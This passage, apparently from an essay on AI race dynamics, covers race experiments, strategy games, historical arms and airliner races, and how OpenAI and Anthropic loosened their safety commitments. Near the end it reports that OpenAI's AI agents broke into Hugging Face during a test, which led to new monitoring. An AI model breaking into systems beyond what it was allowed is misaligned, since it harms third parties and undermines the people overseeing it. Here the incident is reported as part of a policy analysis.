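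The safe outcome at 90 per cent depends heavily on the rule that only winners can suffer a setback. When a Conditionally Safe player meets an Always Unsafe one, it falls half a step behind in the first round and then matches every UNSAFE move without catching up. Because it loses the race, it keeps its income of about 17 units over nine rounds, while a player who had chosen UNSAFE from the start would expect 7. A real company that cut its testing could still have an accident while in second place.

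The model also fits the data loosely. If simulated players reliably copy the better strategy, UNSAFE play almost disappears at a 90 per cent maximum, whereas real participants chose it 56 per cent of the time. To get closer, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying very unreliable. At their best-fitting setting, a player comparing two strategies has only about a 60 per cent chance of adopting the one that earns 40 units more, compared with 50 per cent if the choice were random. Simulated players also switch strategy at random fairly often. A population this noisy stays spread across all four strategies, so the fit gives little reason to think that participants were close to any attractor.

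### From £2 to a frontier developer

The small prize is a reason for caution, although the direction of any bias is unclear. People may take chances with £2 that they would never take with a company. They may also think less carefully, which would add noise and hide a real response to risk. Unlike these participants, executives have boards and staff to argue with them, and they make decisions over months.

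The experiment also leaves out harm to anyone else. A setback cost the winner their own earnings but didn't affect the opponent or the public. If a setback could hurt others, some people would take more care, while some would take less because part of the harm would fall on someone else. The results can't be used to distinguish these responses, and many of the worries about AI concern this kind of shared danger.

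Participants saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round. AI developers mostly see each other's products, and may learn about a change in safety work late or not at all. This difference probably matters too, because it is much harder to match a rival's caution without seeing it. The tendency of SAFE choices to spread may therefore carry over to AI development less well than the tendency to respond to a visible burst of speed.

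### The Intelligence Rising games

The strategy game Intelligence Rising gives players far more freedom and roles closer to those of real decision-makers. The page *Intelligence Rising*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, describes sessions of about four hours in which four to twelve players act as political leaders, company heads and their advisers. A session often covers ten to fourteen years, with each turn representing two years. Past players include doctoral students in AI and people at leading AI laboratories.

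Usually four teams play, two as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two as technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree" that determines which advances require others. The teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and a facilitator then works out the consequences for everyone at once.

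*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; preprint October 2024) draws lessons from 43 of these games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its evidence is what the game's three senior facilitators observed over almost 200 hours of play, which a specialist collected in a structured way. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the paper's finding that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms", and that firms stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. "Generally" is the facilitators' judgement, and is much less precise than a count of games would be.

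Falling behind matters in these games too, and the results are more violent than in the experiment. Axios reports that governments in the games that see themselves as losing sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI system. None of the formal models of developers includes this move. If companies expected it, holding a large lead could become dangerous.

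The games also let players make agreements, which the experiment's rules did not. With a 90 per cent maximum risk, a promise to stay safe could have been worth over a pound more to each participant than constant UNSAFE play, but they had no way to make one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list international agreements and challenges to their robustness among the recurring themes in Intelligence Rising. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game dramatically.

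Gruetzemacher told Axios that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables, and that "race conditions" are very sensitive to changes in who does. He added that safety can sometimes still get priority if it counts as part of national security. If a change of government can alter the race that much, several capable competitors will not inevitably race.

These observations are weaker evidence of a tendency to race than 43 games might suggest. CSER describes the teams as having conflicting objectives, so the design pushes them towards rivalry. One of the game's purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and a third member of the research team, James Fox, helped to develop the game and also report its lessons. Facilitators decide how the world responds to a treaty or an unusual policy, so their views of AI politics can affect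 whether cooperation benefits the teams. The games are better at revealing moves that a simple model leaves out, such as a military strike by a government that is losing, than at showing how often real governments or companies would make them.

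## Three earlier races that ended: battleships, nuclear warheads and supersonic airliners

The races to build battleships, nuclear warheads and supersonic airliners went on long enough to show whether restraint lasts for years, which a four-hour game can't. All three ended or slowed sharply, but the first two later picked up again.

### Battleships

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier battleships that they lost most of their military value. Britain had the most old battleships, so it lost the most advantage, and Germany could now compete almost as an equal. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year. The next year British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building ahead of schedule, and Britain ordered eight of its own. Germany had placed some contracts early, but it did not finish its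 ships as soon as the ministers had feared. When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 ships of the new type and Germany had 17.

The race had already slowed by then. From 1912 Germany went back to building two or three ships a year. It did so without a treaty, because Britain kept outbuilding it and the German government gave funding priority to the army it would need against France and Russia. In 1913 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had led the build-up, said he could accept ten German battleships for every sixteen British ones.

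After the First World War, the winners began a new naval race. The United States was building ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships but had thinner armour. Japan wanted eight modern ships of each kind, and by 1921 it was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy. According to the Wikipedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan had 55 per cent as many capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as the United States, but 18 per cent of its GDP.

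The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 stopped this race. It limited total capital ship tonnage to 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan (a 5:5:3 ratio), and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Article III of the *Treaty between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) required all five to "abandon their respective capital ship building programs", except for listed ships and replacements. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the tonnage to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million.

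The replacement rules, which HistoryCentral reproduces, banned nearly all new capital ships for ten years from November 1921. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the ban to the end of 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records. Between the signing of the first treaty in 1922 and the end of 1936, the three largest navies started building only two battleships, both British, which the 1922 treaty expressly permitted.

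The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet because he expected the Americans to shrink theirs in return, making it less of a threat. Both he and his chief naval aide, Katō Kanji, knew that American industry could outbuild Japan's, but the aide concluded that Japan had to prepare as thoroughly as possible for a war he thought inevitable. Japan followed the minister's view in 1922 and the aide's in the 1930s.

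Compliance with the treaty was also easy to check. A battleship took about three years to build, in one of a few large shipyards, and no country could hide one. The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told each other when they started a ship and how much it would weigh. They could lie about a ship's weight more easily than about how many ships they had, and several navies later built cruisers well above the legal limit of 10,000 tons.

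Competition shifted to cruisers, the smaller warships that patrol trade routes. Britain thought it needed 70 of them to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted. Naval Gazing (2018) recounts that the powers ended up setting no limit on the number of ships below 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. Navies then built right up to that size. Weapons and Warfare points out that this hurt Britain, which could not afford enough cruisers of the maximum size and tried to lower the size limit at the next conferences. The three main powers did not agree on numbers for these heavy cruisers until 1930, when they allowed 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

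Politics ended the treaty system. Many Japanese officers found the ratio humiliating, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the 1930 treaty. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of the next conference. The limits expired on 31 December 1936. Britain began building two battleships the next day, and later that year Japan began building *Yamato*, which weighed nearly twice the old per-ship limit.

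By the late 1930s Japan was fighting in China and Germany was rearming, so governments had reasons to want battleships that they had lacked in 1922. In Richardson's equations, that would be a rise in grievance, which moves the balance point. The quick restart of building may therefore not have been a return to the old balance point. The case is better evidence that rivals who distrust each other can hold back for almost fifteen years while a rule is in force.

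### Nuclear warheads

The United States had about 200 nuclear weapons by 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Its stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967. TIME reports that the Soviet Union had fewer than 10,000 then and peaked at 40,159 in 1986. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (2013) estimates that countries have built about 125,000 warheads since 1945, and that these two built about 97 per cent of them.

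The American stockpile shrank while the Soviet one grew. By late 1989 the United States had 22,217 warheads, according to Pentagon figures quoted in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, 29 per cent fewer than at its peak. The Soviet stockpile had roughly quadrupled in the meantime. The explosive power of the American arsenal also declined steadily from the mid-1960s, according to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), with the average yield dropping from over a megaton to just above 200 kilotons.

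Yet the United States was still in the race. It was retiring short-range and air-defence weapons while fitting its long-range missiles with several warheads each, and more accurate missiles could do the same damage with smaller warheads. Although the country slowed down after 1967 as measured by its total stockpile, it sped up as measured by the number of warheads it could land on Soviet territory.

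The steep cuts came at the end of the Cold War. The START treaty of 1991 was the first major attempt to reduce American and Soviet strategic (long-range) arsenals, according to Good Authority. That autumn Presidents Bush and Gorbachev also promised to withdraw most of their short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the world's peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. It notes that the overwhelming majority of the decline since then happened in the 1990s, though officials often credit recent arms control. The Soviet Union was short of money and then ceased to exist, and tens of thousands of warheads lost their purpose. Treaties helped both sides make the cuts but were not the only cause.

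Later treaties relied on detailed checks. New START, in force from 2011, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that both sides used all 18 in 2011 and had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications since the treaty took effect. Each mobile missile had a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before one left the factory so that American satellites could watch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

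Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits after the suspension, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* cites estimates from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI that deployed Russian warheads rose from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026, a modest increase of 13 per cent in about four years. These estimates include weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently. Both countries had planned their new weapons around the treaty's limits, and that planning probably restrained them as much as fear of getting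 caught did.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026. The total is falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use, 9,745, is rising. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports an increase of 141 in a year, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that this was the ninth annual rise in a row. At 141 a year, returning to the 1986 peak would take more than four centuries.

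The growth could become much faster. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and Russia could nearly double their arsenals by loading every missile and bomber to the maximum, though it thinks this highly unlikely. Crews could load the bombers within days or weeks. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) expects both countries to deploy more warheads. It estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. It also reports that American advocates of a larger arsenal cite China's new weapons. The United States and Russia will find it harder to maintain limits on each other's arsenals if the United States is also responding to China's.

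In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought, but they announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has long refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The nuclear race has restarted in a mild form, and it is too early to tell whether it will return to near its old pace.

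### Supersonic airliners

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. The Soviet Union answered with the Tupolev Tu-144, and American manufacturers began government-sponsored studies, according to GE's *The Greatest Program That Never Was*. Boeing won the American competition with a larger and faster design, the 2707. MiGFlug's *The Boeing 2707* reports 122 orders from 26 airlines, but the US government was paying for most of the development.

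Opposition grew partly because tests of sonic booms had shattered windows and brought thousands of complaints, according to Gizmodo Australia. By mid-1968 Boeing had also put off the aircraft's entry into service until the 1980s, and GE Aerospace's *The Greatest Program That Never Was* describes loud objections in Congress to spending so much public money on a private business. The 1971 newspaper editorial *Supersonic flight* remarked that economists and ecologists were for once on the same side, and put the money already spent at $860 million.

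In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted by 215 to 204 to stop funding the supersonic airliner, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported that President Nixon had personally lobbied undecided senators until the vote. His administration tried to revive the project in May and lost by a wider margin, 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). No private investor took the government's place. Congress ended the funding even though the president, the manufacturers and the trade unions all argued that America must not fall behind.

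Leaving the supersonic race did not ruin Boeing. Most of its job cuts in those years came before the vote, when airlines were ordering fewer aircraft, although National Security Journal links the cancellation to more than 60,000 layoffs. Boeing's slower 747 entered service in 1970 and stayed in production for half a century. The competitors that stayed in the race did worse. Only 14 Concordes ever flew for airlines, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. American Heritage later argued that American mistakes had saved the country from a commercial disaster.

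The other two programmes did not follow America's restraint, but rivalry wasn't the only thing that kept them going. A binding agreement can keep a country in a race as well as out of one. When a new British government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, it found that its agreement with France had no withdrawal clause.

### Did the rivals react to each other?

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave the standard account of the nuclear race in a speech in September 1967. He said each side's build-up triggered a reaction from the other, which he called the "action-reaction phenomenon". The American stockpile peaked that year.

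The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this account in "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (1974). He compared American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed and found that the forecasts had usually been too low, although many people believed that the United States had overbuilt because it exaggerated future Soviet forces. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) points to causes inside the United States, namely rivalry between the armed services, a belief that superiority would bring security, and a "hyperactive definition of deterrence". These causes are compatible with a reaction to Moscow, since each service needed Soviet targets to justify its requests, and they may have amplified that reaction.

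Historians of the naval race have a similar dispute. Eckart Kehr argued in 1930 that the German fleet came out of a domestic bargain that gave industrialists warships and landowners grain tariffs. Germany's navy laws fit this account fairly well, because they fixed the number of ships years in advance, whatever Britain did. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert have argued that tight budgets and the threat from France and Russia shaped British naval plans more than Germany did in the years around *Dreadnought*. Matthew Seligmann has replied that British planners were already worried about Germany soon after 1900. The eight ships Britain ordered in 1909 are hard to explain without Germany, since some of the ministers who ordered them had wanted only four.

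Britain was clearly reacting to Germany in 1909, though to a forecast that proved wrong, while Germany mostly followed its own timetable. Whether a race is driven by rivalry or by domestic pressure affects what can end it. An agreement between rivals removes their reasons to fear each other but leaves the domestic pressure in place, which may explain the rush to build cruisers. Where the pressure is mostly domestic, a vote at home can be enough to stop the work, as it was for the Boeing 2707.

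### What AI shares with these races

The AI race has few leading competitors, as these races did. Five countries signed the Washington treaty, two signed New START, and three programmes competed to build a supersonic airliner. However, governments made the naval and nuclear agreements and could bind their own shipyards and armies. Frontier developers are companies, and an agreement among them would not bind a newcomer that copied their methods.

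Most ideas for verifying limits on AI start with hardware, which can be counted because advanced chips come from very few factories and large data centres are hard to hide. But a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and better methods get more out of the same chips. If a treaty capped only the hardware, competition would probably move to software, much as navies moved to cruisers after a treaty capped battleships.

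A bigger difference is that AI developers sell what they build and can use the income to go faster. Battleships and warheads earned nothing, so limiting them saved governments money. The closest parallel is the supersonic airliner, a commercial product that depended on outside funding until its backers lost patience. It had also become less valuable because few countries wanted sonic booms over their cities. The AI race might end in a similar way if customers stopped paying for extra capability, or if an accident made the most powerful models a liability.

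The older races were also slow. If Japan had cheated on the Washington treaty, the United States would have had years to respond before a new battleship was ready. With recursive self-improvement, a few months of cheating might decide an AI race.

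## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies founded for caution that joined the race

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to make the development of advanced AI safer. Both companies made promises about their own conduct, which each could rewrite, whereas the Washington treaty held navies to limits that five governments had agreed on. If competition weakened even these companies' commitments, it would probably weaken those of less careful companies too.

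### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so he thought somebody other than Google should develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before.

OpenAI (2015) did not mention Google when it announced its launch in December 2015. It described itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its donors had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. In the original press release, reproduced by Conn (2015) in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI hoped to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the copy now on its website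 leaves out the word "safely".

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first. OpenAI wanted to avoid "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

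In Armstrong's model, this amounts to a promise of zero enmity towards a trusted rival, which could then take as many precautions as it liked. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough. The Charter also committed the company to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. If OpenAI stayed there, then by the time a rival had even odds of building AGI within two years, OpenAI would probably have similar odds and little reason to think it had lost.

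### The cost of staying at the front

Staying at the cutting edge soon cost more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned, which would take billions of dollars (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore set up a for-profit arm controlled by the non-profit's board. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI repeated that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

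Vice, citing a report in Wired, linked the change to competition with groups such as Google DeepMind. In October 2019, Fortune reported that Altman thought OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". By then Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, as much as its founding donors had committed in total.

OpenAI later cited both the Charter clause and the profit cap as safeguards. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said the cap removed the incentive "to attempt to capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI gave up the cap in 2025. In a letter to employees that year, published by OpenAI, Altman wrote that the founders had not foreseen needing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. He also argued that a cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but less sense in a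 world with many.

Altman's second reason is direct evidence that competition weakened a safeguard. The need for capital is harder to interpret. Larger models worked better regardless of competition, so a laboratory without rivals might also have wanted billions of dollars. But such a laboratory could have waited longer for the money and might have held out for investors who accepted a cap.

OpenAI also changed its mission statement. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) found that the 2024 version had been cut to one sentence that did not mention safety. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) linked the removal of "safely" to the restructuring. This is weaker evidence than the end of the cap because a mission statement is easy to change.

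In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that did not mention stepping aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that the promise was over, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact. The new principles suggest a different form of restraint, in which OpenAI expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais also quotes a blog post from the same month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have the ring. This is hard to reconcile with the Charter clause, under which OpenAI would help one trusted project get it.

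### A safety rule that depends on rivals

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which models are too dangerous to release or develop further. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". According to Fortune (2025), critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

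OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for changing the company's safety requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The last condition prevents the kind of undercutting that drives safety down in Armstrong's model. Suppose that three companies follow OpenAI's rule with safeguards at 80 on some scale, and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 40. The three could lower their safeguards to just above 40, but no further unless the fourth lowered its own, so the least careful company sets the limit. The condition about overall risk may not help much, because once the fourth company's model is available, each of the others can argue that its own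 weaker safeguards add little to the danger.

The same framework contains something close to a pledge to pause. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

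### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues, including his sister Daniela. He later said he would rather pursue his own vision with people he trusted than keep arguing with someone else's. OpenAI had promised to join forces with a safety-conscious rival, but some of its own safety-conscious staff left and started another competitor.

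Anthropic was wary of adding to the race. In "Core Views on AI Safety" (March 2023), it wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and generally did not publish research that would. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic made Claude public the following March. Anthropic may have missed the chance to launch the first popular chatbot by holding Claude back, and the delay did not stop OpenAI from launching one. In March 2024, Anthropic claimed that its newest model, Claude 3 Opus, beat its competitors on most of the common tests.

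In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter protections in place. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

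The pledge stayed in place until February 2026, but Anthropic had already loosened the policy around it. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company moved its comprehensive evaluations from every three months to every six in October 2024, or sooner if its models grew quickly. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

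Anthropic said it made the May change because the main danger at that level was large numbers of people misusing a model through its ordinary interface, and only a few employees could have stolen a model. That may be right, but relaxing a standard just before having to meet it makes the standard look less independent of the company's plans.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) says the RSP led it to build better classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with weapons. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections alone and at reasonable cost, so its pledge to pause never faced a hard test.

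### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other developers do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the second set on its own. The company calls this a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

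Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and newer models were available by the time such trials finished.
- Governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness first, so a pause was unlikely to lead to regulation.
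- The higher levels might require protections that no company could build alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because of what it expected competition to do. Competition was not the only problem, since even a company with no rivals would have had to wait years for security that did not exist yet. But that company could have kept its pledge without falling behind.

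Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. This promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model can make a strong case that its catastrophic risks are contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind.

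In the earlier stag hunt with ten developers, caution spread to everyone once seven were cautious. A developer following Anthropic's second promise would wait until all nine others were cautious. If all ten followed it, they could stay cautious once they all were, but none would have to go first. Anthropic can still choose to slow down without having promised to, as both it and OpenAI did with some of their work later in 2026.

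Critics saw the change as a broken promise. A pledge to pause is useful only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as that point came closer. Defenders replied that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if rivals did not make similar commitments. This is true, but it means the original pledge was much weaker than many people had thought. In Armstrong's model, a leader's commitment makes a rival safer only if the leader can't take it back. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

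### "If we stop, someone less careful leads"

All of these decisions rest on a similar argument, that powerful AI is coming anyway and a careful company should lead before somebody worse does. Altman made this argument about Google. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, cites a version from Musk, who said that if somebody was going to build AGI, he might as well try to be first. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, applies the argument to states, warning that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

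The argument can be correct for every company that uses it and still lead to more competitors and more danger. Suppose that only the developer that wins the race can cause a disaster, and that a lone developer in no hurry has a 10 per cent chance of causing one. A more careful company joins, and both now rush. The chance of disaster becomes 16 per cent if the first developer wins and 12 per cent if the newcomer wins. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 14 per cent, which is higher than before the more careful company joined.

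The newcomer then considers leaving. If the first developer would return to its old pace, the risk would fall to 10 per cent, so leaving is better. But the first developer may keep rushing if its investors have come to expect the faster pace, and the risk would then rise to 16 per cent. In that case the newcomer should stay, even though it was wrong to enter. A third company could then make the same mistake for the same reason.

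These numbers are invented, but they show that defenders of the argument need to establish more than that the newcomer is more careful than the competition. To reduce the overall risk by entering, the newcomer would have to get its own figure below 4 per cent, or bring the first developer's below 8 by making it more careful too.

Anthropic's chief executive has partly conceded that the company sped up its rivals, acknowledging in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field" (Amodei, 2026). The size of this effect is hard to estimate, because AI would also have advanced without Anthropic. OpenAI's effect is hard to estimate for the same reason, although rivals reacted much more visibly to its release of ChatGPT.

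The argument also depends on how much worse the next company would be. If Anthropic had stopped in early 2026, OpenAI or Google would probably have led, and Anthropic describes their safety frameworks as broadly similar to its own. The more successfully Anthropic persuades its rivals to copy its precautions, the less harm it would do by stopping. Anthropic could reply that its rivals would drop those precautions once it was gone. This is plausible, but it would mean that Anthropic's influence on them is shallow.

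### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic mainly by arguing that a careful company can make the others more careful. He calls this a "race to the top". He says it means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting something like market pressure spread them, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

He gives recruitment as an example. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks those who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. "Almost without fail", he writes, the other companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates say so. He reports similar effects among customers and in the media.

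This could work, because few people can do frontier research and every developer wants them. But Amodei is the only source for this pattern, and he does not name a practice or a company that adopted one. The method also needs a practice that candidates can see and that a company can adopt without losing much else. A rival would give up far more by matching a six-month delay than by publishing a safety report, and might choose to lose the candidate instead.

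Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on thezvi, likes the recruitment effect but thinks other companies may overestimate the importance of X. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to show they fit its culture, so they may cite X whether or not it affected their decision. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is running two races. It races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a "race to the top" on safety, and it draws others into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can lead on safety without leading on capability, though with less influence. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how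 the company would discover this in time.

Some of Anthropic's safety researchers also lost confidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter gave few details, so it is better evidence of the pressure than of Anthropic giving in to it on any particular decision.

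OpenAI had similar departures earlier. Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling advanced AI, left in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped). He soon joined Anthropic, which fits Amodei's claim that careful companies attract good people. But such moves also leave the less careful company with fewer people arguing for caution, so recruitment can widen the gap in caution between companies as well as close it.

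### What rivals copied

The best evidence for the race to the top is what Anthropic's rivals adopted. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI released a first version of its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind released one in May 2024. Anthropic takes credit for encouraging both frameworks, as well as the classifiers against biological weapons that OpenAI later added to GPT-5. The timing is consistent with that claim, but all three companies faced the same risks and heard from the same outside experts, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have done much of this anyway.

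OpenAI confirmed one case in a footnote to its 2025 framework, writing that its use of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". In another footnote, it acknowledged that a framework from Meta, the owner of Facebook, informed some of its criteria, so Anthropic was not the only company that others learned from.

Two examples from autumn 2026 are less clear. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Mowshowitz praises both commitments but reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. In October OpenAI reorganised its guidelines for model behaviour around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares the new guidelines to the written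 "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its models. However, OpenAI had published such guidelines for years and was under pressure after an accident of its own.

Some of the copied practices have become law. GovAI notes that company frameworks of this kind were a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. This may be the most durable result of Anthropic's example, because a company can't rewrite a law when its competitors catch up. The laws mostly require developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but let them decide how strict that plan is.

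Most of what rivals copied did little to slow them down. OpenAI accepted a much larger burden only after July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The Next Web reports that OpenAI then required a new kind of monitoring, which uses about 20 per cent more computing, for its most capable training runs. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow the release of its models.

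## ChatGPT, Google's response and competition for customers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than ten weeks later, Google announced a competitor built on technology it had kept from the public since 2021. This is the clearest case so far of one AI company's product changing what another did, though faster releases don't necessarily mean faster progress.

### The chatbot Google held back

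In May 2021, Google unveiled LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, but let outsiders try it only in small, restricted demonstrations. Two engineers who had worked on its chatbots, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they were frustrated by Google's refusal to release their work.

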